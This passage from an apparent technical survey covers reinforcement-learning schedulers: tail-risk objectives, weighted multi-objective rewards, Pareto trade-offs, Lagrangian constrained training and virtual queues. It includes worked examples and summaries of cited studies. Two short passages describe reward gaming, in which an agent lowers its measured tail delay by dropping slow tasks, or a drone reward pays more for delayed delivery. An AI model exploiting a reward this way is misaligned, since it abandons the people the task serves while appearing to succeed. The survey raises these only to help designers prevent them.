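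The scheduler estimates τ as it runs. It raises the estimate by 0.95 of a small step after each task slower than the current estimate and lowers it by 0.05 of a step after each faster one, so the estimate settles where 5% of tasks are slower.

This rate stays flat once a task has passed the threshold, unlike the rate under a squared penalty. Two late tasks have the same rate even if one is far later, and dividing by the work required puts the shorter one first. The CVaR term alone therefore doesn't rule out starvation among late tasks. Feng and colleagues add a separate rule that prioritises work that has been ready for 180 seconds.

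The quantity CVaR is applied to also matters. The language-model scheduler in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* ranks each request by its expected length plus 0.1 to 0.5 times the CVaR of its predicted length. This CVaR covers the tail of one request's possible lengths, not the tail of the delays. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the cost of a single operating period in steady state, which makes it suitable for controlling bad hours or days.

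Most CVaR training methods use the total reward of an episode, so they can miss starvation entirely. Suppose every episode has 999 tasks that take a minute each and one that takes 500 minutes. Every episode then has the same total, so the CVaR of the totals equals their average, and the tail objective adds no incentive to help the slow task.

### Why training on rare slow cases is noisy

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, describe the standard way to train on the worst episodes. The agent runs N episodes, and training keeps only the share q with the lowest total reward. If v is the reward at the edge of that group, the estimated direction of improvement is

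(1/(qN)) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − v) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where the first sum runs over the episodes kept, Rᵢ is an episode's total reward, and the last part is the change to the network that would make each of its decisions more probable. Since Rᵢ − v is negative or zero, training makes the decisions in the worst episodes less probable.

With q at 5%, training discards 95 of every 100 episodes. If the episodes vary equally, an average over the remaining five has about 4.5 times the random error of an average over all 100. A designer can compensate by running 20 times as many episodes.

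Because training discards the better episodes, the agent also learns nothing directly from an episode that a new decision lifts out of the worst 5%. Training stalls when the worst episodes are all equally bad, because every Rᵢ − v is then zero. A cap on the delay penalty makes this more likely, since several disastrous episodes can all reach it.

Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode but count any reward above a cap as equal to the cap. They proved that this gives the same best policy if the cap equals the threshold v of that policy. The threshold isn't known beforehand, so they estimate it during training. In a maze task with random penalties, all six of their runs found the best policy for the worst cases. None of the standard method's runs reached the goal, and a stronger version of it found the best policy in two of six runs. The results depended heavily on the lowest cap allowed,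 and none of the tests involved scheduling.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the best decision can also depend on what has already happened in the episode, so Mead and colleagues add the total reward so far to the agent's state. This total summarises the episode's past, much as a task's age records how long that task has waited.

### What tail objectives have achieved in scheduling

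Feng and colleagues tested their scheduler on language-model agents that alternate between calling a shared model and using software tools. The scheduler decides which waiting call to send to the model next and how much unfinished work to allow at the model. They worked out its priority rule by hand instead of training it. In the best case, the scheduler cut the 95th percentile of completion time to 568 seconds, from 1,986 seconds when every call was sent immediately. At the lightest loads, the two methods performed almost identically.

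The results include no averages, so we can't tell whether this improvement increased the average delay. Its cause is also uncertain. With the same limit on unfinished work, the new ordering cut the 95th percentile by about 60% compared with first come, first served, but it favours short calls as well as late tasks, and no test removes the CVaR term alone. Each result comes from one run of 100 tasks, so about five tasks determine the 95th percentile.

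Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Version Age of Information Scheduling*, trained an agent on CVaR. The agent chooses which of 20 users may send an update over a wireless channel, to limit how many versions the receiver falls behind. This is a measure of staleness rather than task delay, but a neglected user's staleness also grows with time. Compared with a standard reinforcement-learning agent, the CVaR agent lowered average staleness by 17.2% in the worst 25% of cases and by 12.1% overall.

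The agent avoids discarding experience by learning 64 points of the distribution of future rewards for each action, then choosing the action with the highest average over the lowest quarter of those points. It also had a slightly lower overall average than a similar agent trained on expected reward. The second agent did not learn the distribution, so better learning may explain part of the gain. As with the elevators, an improvement in both measures implies that the agent trained on the average had not reached the lowest average possible.

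The UniBoost test described earlier shows the trade-off more clearly, though for a hand-built scheduler. Compared with SRPT using exact request lengths, UniBoost had a 35% lower 99th percentile but a 19% higher average. SRPT was a strong benchmark for the average, so there was less room to improve both.

An agent can also reduce measured tail delay by dropping the slowest tasks. *Fast DRL-based scheduler configuration tuning for reducing tail latency in edge-cloud jobs* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent to choose settings for existing cluster schedulers, including how many overdue tasks to restart and how many to discard, and reports an average reduction of 21.66% in tail delay. If the delay statistics exclude discarded tasks, the agent can earn a higher reward by abandoning the tasks that a tail objective should protect. The penalty for discarding a task therefore needs to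 be at least as large as the penalty for finishing it late.

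## What happens when several goals are added together with weights?

Changing the penalty on waiting can protect the slowest tasks, but it doesn't account for electricity, machine time or fairness between users. Designers usually include these by measuring each one as a cost, multiplying it by a chosen weight and adding the results:

r = −(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

where cᵢ is the i-th cost in a time step and wᵢ is its weight. This requires no new training method. As *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, a fixed weighting of several rewards is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on their weighted sum.

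The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their goals. In the earlier example, a minute of delay cost the operator $1 and a machine-minute cost $3, so weights of 1 and 3 make the total penalty equal to the total cost in dollars. A weighted sum is the right reward if the operator knows these prices and they stay constant. But few operators have a dollar figure for unfairness or for one very long wait.

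### Practical problems with weights

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the cost it multiplies. If a designer switches delay from minutes to seconds and keeps the same weights, delay counts 60 times as much against energy as before. *Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to GPU Job Scheduling* (Shao, 2024) measures unfairness by the standard deviation of waiting times instead of the variance because the standard deviation has the same unit as the average wait. Doubling every wait doubles both the average and the standard deviation, but it would quadruple the variance.

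The relative sizes of the penalty terms also change with load. Under equal sharing, the average completion time is 2 task lengths at a load of 0.5 and 20 at 0.95. If the energy term stays at about 5, delay makes up 29% of the total penalty at the lower load and 80% at the higher one. That is correct if the weights are real prices, because delay costs more in a busy system. But if the designer chose the weights to balance the two terms at a load of 0.5, the terms will be badly out of balance at 0.95. Dividing each term by its typical recent value keeps them similar in size, but then a minute of delay counts for less when delays are long.

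Different terms can count the same thing. If a reward has terms for the average wait, the spread of waits and the longest wait, one very late task worsens all three. That task then has a higher effective weight than any the designer set.

Many designers simply adjust the weights until the results look right. Shao's reward for the agent that chooses jobs is

−(αμ_w + (1 − α)σ_w + βμ_r)

where μ_w is the average wait, σ_w the standard deviation of waits and μ_r the average running time. The average wait is there because an agent rewarded only for equal waits could delay everyone. Shao tried every combination of α from 0 to 1 and β from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 110 combinations, and kept the one with the best results, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

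The thesis evaluates schedulers by average completion time plus the standard deviation of waits, which gives a minute of waiting and a minute of running the same weight. However, the chosen reward gives running time only 40% of the weight of waiting time. The weights that train the best scheduler can therefore differ from those that reflect what its designer wants.

### A policy that no weighting selects

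Better tuning can't fix every problem. Suppose a scheduler could follow any of three policies, with these results in minutes:

- A has an average delay of 2 and a longest wait of 50.
- B has an average delay of 5 and a longest wait of 30.
- C has an average delay of 6 and a longest wait of 10.

All three are Pareto-optimal, because moving from any one to another improves one figure and worsens the other. Let the total penalty be the average delay plus w times the longest wait. A beats B when

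2 + 50w < 5 + 30w

which means w is below 0.15. C beats B when

6 + 10w < 5 + 30w

which means w is above 0.05. Every possible weight is below 0.15 or above 0.05, so B always loses to at least one of the others.

| Weight w | A | B | C | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | A |
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | A and C |
| 0.15 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | C |
| 0.5 | 27 | 20 | 11 | C |

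A designer who gradually raises the weight gets A until w reaches 0.1, then C, and never B. On a graph of average delay against longest wait, the straight line from A to C has a longest wait of 20 at B's average delay of 5. B's longest wait is 30, so B is on the worse side of the line. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe such points as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

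B is still the best choice for an operator who has promised that no task will wait more than 30 minutes and otherwise wants the lowest average delay. Using C on three days out of four and A on the fourth would break that promise, because some task waits 50 minutes on the days when A runs. This mix gives an average delay of 5 and an average longest wait of 20, which looks better than B, but it makes B unnecessary only if the operator cares about averages over many days.

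Other formulas do select B. For example, the larger of (average delay)/5 and (longest wait)/30 is 1.67 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so B has the lowest value. Ordinary training can't minimise this value directly, because the larger of two totals is not a sum of rewards over time.

If every weight is above zero, the best policy under a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates this classical result. If the weight on the longest wait were zero, a policy with an average of 2 and a longest wait of 60 would tie with A.

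### A trade-off on a GPU cluster

Shao tested the trained scheduler, AttentiveSched, against nine others on a simulated cluster of 64 graphics processors. The table covers 534 jobs from an Alibaba cluster, with times in simulation steps. The last column gives the weights on the spread of waits at which each scheduler has the lowest weighted sum, and is calculated from the thesis's figures. DAS is another learned scheduler, and MOSA searches through possible schedules.

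| Scheduler | Average completion time | Standard deviation of waits | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 18.16 | 26.20 | below 0.26 |
| DAS | 21.66 | 14.62 | never |
| AttentiveSched | 21.73 | 12.60 | 0.26 to 1.88 |
| MOSA | 23.63 | 11.59 | above 1.88 |

For each of the other six schedulers, at least one of these four does as well or better on both measures. Shao gives both measures a weight of 1, which makes AttentiveSched the winner. An operator who gave even waits less than about a quarter of the other measure's weight would do better with shortest job first, which needs no training.

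Like B, DAS does not score best under any weighting, although no other scheduler in the comparison beats it on both measures. Overlooking it loses little here, because its average completion time is only 0.07 steps shorter than AttentiveSched's.

Shao also trained AttentiveSched with three different rewards and tested each version on 185 jobs from a later Alibaba record.

| Reward | Average wait | Standard deviation of waits | Average completion time | Makespan |
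|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, spread of waits and running time | 3.17 | 3.24 | 19.76 | 196 |
| Average wait and spread of waits | 3.21 | 3.00 | 20.31 | 226 |
| Completion time | 3.65 | 4.07 | 19.82 | 191 |

Dropping the running-time term made waits 7% more even but lengthened the makespan by 15%. The version trained only on completion time had the most uneven waits. It should have had the lowest average completion time, but its average was slightly higher than the first version's. Imperfect training or chance probably accounts for differences that small.

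### Alternatives to one fixed weighting

A designer can train one policy for each of many weightings and let the operator choose after seeing the results. It is easier to choose between an average wait of 2 minutes with a longest wait of 50 and an average of 6 with a longest of 10 than between weights of 0.08 and 0.12. Vamplew and colleagues argue that learning many policies also lets an agent adapt almost at once when its goals change. But this approach takes extra training, and trying more weights will still not find B.

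A single network can also take the weights as part of its input. Once it has been trained on many weightings, the operator can raise the weight on delay at rush hour without retraining it. With many goals, there are too many combinations of weights to cover well. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore compresses the rewards into a smaller number before training the network. If each compressed reward is a positively weighted sum of the original rewards plus a constant, the best policies for the compressed rewards are also Pareto-optimal for the original goals. The paper reports that it is difficult to construct any other kind of function with this property.

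Another option is to rank the goals by priority. If average delay comes first, the longest wait matters only between policies with exactly equal averages, so the result is A. If the longest wait comes first, the result is C. Exact ties are rare, so the lower-priority goal seldom matters unless the designer allows some slack. For example, the designer can limit average delay to at most 3.5 minutes above the lowest average, then choose the policy whose longest wait is shortest, which is B.

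A *welfare function* combines the results of several users into one number, often in a way that favours whoever is worst off. Max-min and proportional fairness, described earlier, are welfare functions. *Learning to Schedule in Parallel-Server Queues with Stochastic Bilinear Rewards* (Kim and Vojnović, 2021) adds weighted proportional fairness to a second goal, matching each job to a server that suits it. The scheduler has to learn which matches are good, and a parameter V sets how much weight good matches get relative to short queues.

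For any fixed weight V, the expected queue length stays below a fixed limit. If V grows with the square root of the planned running time, the upper limit on total reward lost to bad matches grows at roughly the same rate. Making a run four times as long then roughly halves the limit on loss per step but doubles the limit on queue length. Kim and Vojnović's results therefore let the operator partly predict the effects of choosing V, although upper limits are a poor guide to typical performance.

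### Averaging before or after the welfare function

With a welfare function, the designer also has to decide when to average. Suppose two users each submit a task every day. Under policy P, a coin toss decides whose task takes 1 minute and whose takes 9. Under policy Q, both tasks take 6 minutes.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's average over many days, then the worst-off user | 5 | 6 |
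| The worst-off user each day, then the average over days | 9 | 6 |

P is better if returns are averaged before the goals are combined into one score, and Q is better if they are averaged afterwards. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call these criteria *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*, respectively. Averaging first suits regular users, whose good and bad days balance out, while averaging last suits people who use the system once, such as patients in an emergency. The order makes no difference for weighted sums, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

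RLScheduler's fairness reward mixes the two, because it uses the worst-off user in each episode and training then averages over episodes. If a user does badly in one episode, doing well in the next does not offset it.

The best decision under a welfare function can depend on the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses which of two rewards to collect, with the goal of making the smaller total as large as possible. The best choice depends on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. A scheduler likewise needs each user's past delays in its state. With that information, it could improve on P by giving today's fast slot to whoever had the slow one yesterday.

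### A medical-drone scheduler with about 30 weights

*A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2026) shows how complicated a weighted reward can become. Its system, CEDA, trains five simulated drones to bring supplies to up to 50 patients. Each patient is classed as Critical, Urgent or Stable, and a drone has to arrive within 220 time steps.

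The stated objective gives equal weight to the share of patients served in time and to the same share weighted by urgency. The training reward, however, has about 30 hand-set values, covering waiting, deaths, wind, weak radio signals, batteries, collisions, landing and fairness.

Calyam and colleagues describe six mechanisms that discourage the drones from neglecting any class of patient, including a waiting penalty that is the same for every patient, a reward for approaching the nearest patient of any class, and a penalty for drones that crowd together. They write that "no single component guarantees equitable service" and rely on the combination, together with explicit rewards for fairness and for reaching Critical patients sooner.

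Several of these terms penalise the same delay. If a Critical patient waits another 100 steps, the reward for the delivery falls by 10, each drone receives a further penalty of 1.5, and the response-time reward may also fall.

The weights also don't reliably show what the designers value. The penalty is 300 when a drone tries to land in the wrong place and 30 when a Stable patient dies. The larger penalty is presumably meant to stop the drones from wasting moves.

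One term can reward delay. The delivery reward is proportional to the time left on the patient's timer multiplied by the patient's current urgency (1, 2 or 3), which rises as the patient deteriorates. By the paper's formulas, a Stable patient who deteriorates quickly can become Critical after 77 steps. Delivering to that patient at step 50 earns 5.7 from this term, but waiting until step 77 earns 14.3. Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't always fall as a patient waits. The drones can't observe how fast each patient will deteriorate, which makes the flaw harder to exploit.

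The trained drones behaved as intended. In 100 test episodes, the average response took 70 steps for Critical patients, 79 for Urgent and 93 for Stable. About 96% of patients received their supplies, and the share served was nearly equal across the classes (Jain's index was close to 1). Episodes could run for up to 800 steps, but new patients stopped arriving at step 400, so the test doesn't cover a lasting overload.

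It is unclear how much of this success comes from the reward. Four other learning algorithms trained on the same reward served between 54% and 94% of patients. In the simulator used for training, CEDA's delivery rate did not differ significantly from that of a hand-written rule that sends drones to the nearest patients. In a more realistic flight simulation, CEDA's rate fell from 97% to 70%, and the nearest-patient rule's rate was 64%. Calyam and colleagues tested removing information from the agent's inputs but did not test removing terms from its reward, so it is unknown which of the 30 values matter.

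### Where the weights come from

Designers and operators usually set weights by judgement or trial and error, as Shao and Calyam and colleagues did. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains language models to search for information, sets its weight more systematically. It limits the bonus for useful searching to 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores zero. Before choosing this weight, the researchers tested several candidates on 3,840 saved runs and checked how often each reversed the ranking of two runs. A scheduler's designer could do the same with saved schedules, for example to check whether a new energy term would make a schedule with a starved job outrank one without.

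A break-even weight, such as Levinson's 2.42 for pedestrians in Sydney, can also make the choice more concrete. A council doesn't need to know anything about reinforcement learning to debate whether a minute of a pedestrian's time should count 2.42 times as much as a minute of a vehicle occupant's.

People can also state preferences between pairs of outcomes, and a program can look for weights that fit. In the three-policy example, an operator who prefers C to A must have a weight above 0.1. But no weight fits an operator who prefers B to both, since B beats A only above 0.15 and beats C only below 0.05. A program that assumes a weighted sum would treat one of these preferences as a mistake and recommend A or C.

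*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* examines learned rewards that are mixtures of the true goals. The best policy under a weighting of these rewards is still Pareto-optimal for the true goals, provided that every true goal has a positive weight overall. This protects against wasteful policies, but A and C are both Pareto-optimal, and an operator may strongly prefer one.

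Demonstrations give less precise information about the weight, because a dispatcher who always works as in A could have any weight from 0 to 0.1. In *apprenticeship learning*, the agent can skip the weights and learn to match the expert's behaviour, but it then also copies any neglect of long tasks. DL2, one of the learned schedulers in Shao's comparison, learns first from records of past jobs and then by reinforcement learning. On the 534 Alibaba jobs, its average completion time was the same as DAS's, but the standard deviation of its waits was 19.7 steps, compared with 14.6 for DAS. The two schedulers differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about learning from past records.

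Language models can help to turn a request in ordinary words into a reward. *VORTEX* (2025) uses one to adjust a reward so that it reflects human preferences as well as performance. The combined objective is

λU − (1 − λ)Div(D_π ‖ D_pref)

where U is the performance on the main task, D_π describes how the policy divides its service among different groups, D_pref is the division people want, and Div measures the difference between the two. The paper proves that optimising this objective is equivalent to optimising a single reward with suitable extra terms. Someone still has to choose λ, and the proof doesn't help if the language model has misunderstood the request.

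### Can one number express every goal?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They used "reward" to mean a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of goals as well as attitudes to risk. They saw methods for several goals as solutions to special cases.

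Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They argued that a weighted sum can't reach every good trade-off, as B illustrates, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also considered it risky to build very capable AI systems that maximise one number, even if that would work.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a goal can be expressed as a single numerical reward for each step if and only if the underlying preferences meet five conditions. One of these, independence, requires that someone who prefers X to Y still does so when each is mixed with the same third option.

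A limit can break this condition. Suppose an operator wants the lowest average delay, provided that the longest wait averages no more than 30 minutes. B meets the limit and A does not, so the operator prefers B to A. Now suppose each policy is mixed with C, with a coin toss deciding each day which of the two to run. The mixture of A and C has an average delay of 4 and an average longest wait of 30, while the mixture of B and C has 5.5 and 20. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the operator now prefers the one with A, which has the lower average delay, and the preference has reversed.

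The coin toss between A and C is the best this operator can do. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a goal with a limit may require a random policy, whereas a single reward can always be maximised without one.

Skalse and Abate proved more generally that if one reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of several goals, that combination must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, a single reward therefore can't express priority orderings, max-min fairness or limits. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) found in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that priority orderings of rewards are still fairly easy to work with, because the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. This is not true of problems with limits.

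Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly because training rarely finds the best one. A reward that only has to make one chosen policy the best is easy to design if that policy is fixed and deterministic. Rewarding copies of that policy's decisions would work, for instance, but only someone who already had the policy could write that reward.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that having several goals doesn't by itself rule out a single reward, because the state can include whatever determines the goals' current weights. Similarly, the squared waiting penalty becomes an ordinary reward once the state includes each task's age.

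*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a case where the extra information is essential. An agent chooses between work and play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for one day and then working forever has a total value of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working. The same calculation applies every day, so the agent plays forever, which has a value of only 1.00.

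A scheduler could starve overnight jobs if it discounted delay steeply for interactive requests and gently for overnight jobs. Each time it chose what to run, it would postpone the overnight jobs again while planning to start them next. Pitis proved that no single reward based on the original state can consistently combine goals with different discount factors. The proposed remedy adds one number per goal to the state so that the agent takes earlier postponements into account.

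## Can a limit on starvation or unfairness be made a constraint in training?

Many operators can't say how much average delay they would accept in exchange for a shorter longest wait, but they know which waits are unacceptable. *Constrained training* starts from such a limit. The agent minimises average delay while keeping other costs below stated levels:

minimise D(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

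Here D(π) is the expected delay under policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected value of the i-th cost in an episode, and dᵢ is its limit. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. A cost could be the longest wait, the gap between two users' average slowdowns, or the number of tasks that wait more than an hour.

### Learning the weight during training

The most common method, Lagrangian training, turns the limit back into a weight but finds the weight automatically. With one limit, the combined objective is

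L(π, λ) = D(π) + λ(C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is never negative. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ makes L as large as one likes. If the policy meets the limit, L is highest at λ = 0, where only the delay remains. The policy whose highest possible L is lowest therefore solves the constrained problem.

Training alternates between two steps. The agent first trains for a while on the reward −(delay + λ × cost). The program then measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

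λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price for breaking the limit.

The three policies from the previous section can illustrate the loop. Policy A has an average delay of 2 minutes and a longest wait of 50 minutes, B has 5 and 30, and C has 6 and 10. Suppose the limit on the expected longest wait is 40 minutes, η is 0.004, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

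| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Longest wait | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 50 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | A | 50 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | A | 50 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.12 | C | 10 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | A | 50 | +0.04 |

The cycle repeats from round 5. A is best while the multiplier is below 0.1, and C is best above it. B never appears because it is not best at any value of the multiplier.

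### Why multipliers overshoot

A smaller step size reduces the swings but slows the response. If η is ten times smaller, the multiplier eventually stays close to 0.1, but the agent breaks the limit in each of the first 25 rounds.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to explain the swings. The usual update is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated violation instead of the current one. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, so it pushes the cost well below the limit. It then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again.

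Their remedy adds a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to a rising cost. In a simulated robot task, the cost swung above and below its limit throughout training under the usual update. The extra terms greatly reduced the violations. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) also tried this remedy on their own control tasks. Training became more stable, but the final policies performed about the same as those from ordinary Lagrangian training.

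Old data can delay the response further. *ATLAS* (2026) trains a scheduler that sends wildlife-monitoring data by satellite, and updates its multipliers from the average cost in a sample of stored experience. Some of that experience may come from earlier policies, so the average can differ from the current policy's cost.

### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) applies the limit directly at each update instead of converting it into a price. From runs of the current policy π, the method predicts how a small change to a new policy π′ would affect delay and cost. It then looks for the change with the largest predicted improvement in delay, subject to two conditions:

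C(π) + predicted change in C ≤ d

KL(π, π′) ≤ δ

KL is a standard measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The second condition keeps the change small, because predictions from the old policy's runs are reliable only for similar policies.

Suppose the longest wait currently averages 38 minutes against a limit of 40, and a proposed change would cut average delay by 1 minute but add 5 minutes to the longest wait. If the effects are proportional, the method can take only 40% of that step, which cuts average delay by 0.4 minutes and brings the average longest wait to the limit.

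*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that its method bounds the worst possible violation at each update but doesn't rule violations out. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no small change can fix it, the method needs a different kind of step. A related method, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), makes a recovery update that only reduces the constrained quantity. It also checks each update afterwards and shortens the step if the new policy breaks the limit, because its predictions are approximate.

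These safeguards make the method slower and harder to implement, and they don't always give better results. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on a set of simulated robot tasks in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

### A limit that holds only on average

In the worked example, the agent uses A in three rounds out of four and C in the other. This mixture has an average delay of 3 minutes and an average longest wait of exactly 40 minutes, so it meets the limit. B, the best single policy within the limit, has a higher average delay of 5 minutes. But with the mixture, some task still waits 50 minutes in three runs out of four.

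Stopping training doesn't produce the mixture either. Stopping after round 3 gives A, which breaks the limit, and stopping after round 4 gives C, which has twice the mixture's average delay.

The example agrees with a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which states that for a broad class of policies, solving for the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. At the best multiplier, 0.1, L is 3 for both A and C, which equals the mixture's average delay. The multiplier gives the right value, but because A and C are tied, it doesn't determine how often to use each.

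*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy. Its method includes the multiplier in the agent's state and continues to update it after training. In the three-policy example, the scheduler would then keep cycling through A, A, A and C in live use, which produces the right mixture. The 50-minute waits would remain, because the limit allows them.

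### Limits on probabilities, percentiles and single runs

A designer can rule out more long waits by changing what the limit applies to. The table shows the lowest average delay achievable with A, B, C or a random mixture of them under four versions of a 40-minute limit, assuming each policy performs the same in every run.

| The longest wait must stay within 40 minutes | Best choice | Average delay | Runs over 40 minutes |
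|---|---|---|---|
| On average over all runs | A 75%, C 25% | 3 | 75% |
| In at least 90% of runs | A 10%, B 90% | 4.7 | 10% |
| On average over the worst 10% of runs | A 5%, B 95% | 4.85 | 5% |
| In every run | B | 5 | None |

The standard method can handle a limit on a probability, because if the cost is 1 when a run breaks the 40-minute limit and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of breaking it. Requiring the 90th percentile to stay within 40 minutes means requiring at least 90% of runs to do so. The limit on the worst 10% of runs is a limit on conditional value at risk. *TRC* (2023) combines this kind of limit with small, constrained policy updates.

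*Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) sets a minimum success rate for computing tasks that vehicles send to nearby servers. The multiplier on this constraint rises, up to a cap, when the recent success rate falls below the target. The paper rejects a fixed penalty because such a penalty can't adapt when violations persist.

Sometimes a separate limit is unnecessary. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling* (2025) considers limiting the probability that a packet arrives late, but instead rewards the amount of data that arrives on time. It reports that this delivers more data on time and makes training converge better. The approach works because a late packet has no value in this setting, whereas a late passenger or computing job still needs to be served.

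The designer also has to choose which delays a percentile covers. *VelServe* (2026), a scheduler for language models, limits the gaps between the tokens of an answer. Suppose 100 answers have 500 gaps each. A limit on the 99th percentile of all 50,000 gaps allows 500 long ones, which could all be in one answer. *VelServe* therefore applies the limit to each answer's 99th percentile, which allows only five long gaps per answer. Its capacity measure still allows up to 10% of requests to miss their targets.

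### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues aim to meet the limit in every run. Their method gives the agent a budget, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and includes the remaining budget in the state. Once the budget drops below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the ordinary cost at each step. As the size chosen for this penalty tends to infinity, the problem approaches one in which the agent must stay within budget with probability 1.

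Tests of this method used simulated pendulums and robots. On one pendulum task, every test run stayed within the limit, while Lagrangian training and constrained policy optimisation both had runs that exceeded it. On a harder pendulum task, those two methods met the limit on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others. A scheduler could similarly meet an average limit while treating tasks very badly on busy days, if it treated them very well on quiet ones.

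The guarantee is only approximate in practice. A few runs still exceeded the budget in the more complex robot tasks. On the harder pendulum task, penalties of 10,000 or more increased the number of violations, probably because of numerical problems. The method also adds one number to the state for each limit, so a separate limit on every waiting task would need a budget for each task.

### Virtual queues

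A *virtual queue* is a running count of how far a scheduler has fallen short of a target. It contains no actual tasks. For a service quota, the update at each step is

Z ← max(0, Z + service owed − service delivered)

Suppose at least half of a group's jobs must finish on time. If four jobs arrive and one finishes on time, the group is one short, so its debt is 1. If the same happens again, the debt rises to 2. If two jobs then arrive and three finish on time, the debt returns to 0. The scheduler adds the debt, usually multiplied by a constant, to the priority of the group's jobs, so a neglected group moves up the queue.

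A virtual queue uses the same arithmetic as a Lagrange multiplier, but it changes during live operation, so it can respond to what has just happened. Ordinary Lagrangian training adjusts the multiplier only between episodes.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compared Lagrange multipliers with virtual queues on a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. Each station could be on for at most 60% of time slots, and each user could switch stations in at most 1.5% of them. Virtual queues needed 10 training episodes, while most of the multiplier versions needed 70.

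Virtual queues did worse when budgets were tight or episodes short, because the debt starts at zero in each episode. A station that stays on builds up 0.4 units of debt per slot, so if being on is worth 400 units, the debt takes 1,000 slots to outweigh it. By then, the station has used most of the 1,200 slots it is permitted in a 2,000-slot episode. In the test with episodes of that length, all the stations were off at once in 16% to 19% of slots with virtual queues, compared with 3% to 5% with multipliers. Multiplying the energy debt by 8 reduced the share of slots with all stations off from 16.4% to 8.3% for one version.

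Neither method kept individual runs within budget. When Jeong and colleagues removed a final check that blocks actions once a budget is spent, at least 96% of runs exceeded at least one budget under every trained method. Each run had 23 budgets. If the risks were independent, a 13% chance of exceeding each one would be enough to produce that figure.

### The outcome-fair Whittle policy

*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, published in July 2026, uses a virtual queue to protect jobs that are hard to finish on time. Its main example is a charging station with more parked cars than chargers. The policy is a hand-derived rule, but a learned scheduler could use the same kind of virtual queue.

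The rule starts from the Whittle index, a priority score for each job. The index is the smallest payment for leaving the job idle that would make idling as good as serving it. When electricity has a constant price c, a job with time to spare has an index of 1 − c. A job with no time to spare has an index of

1 − c + βᵀ⁻¹[F(B − T + 1) − F(B − T)]

where B is the work left, T is the time left, β is the discount factor and F is the penalty for unfinished work. In the first test, every job with time to spare has an index of 0.8, and a job with none has up to 2.3.

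The outcome-fair version adds the group's debt to the index of each job that can still meet its deadline. Jobs that are certain to miss their deadlines get no extra priority, since serving them would not raise the group's completion rate.

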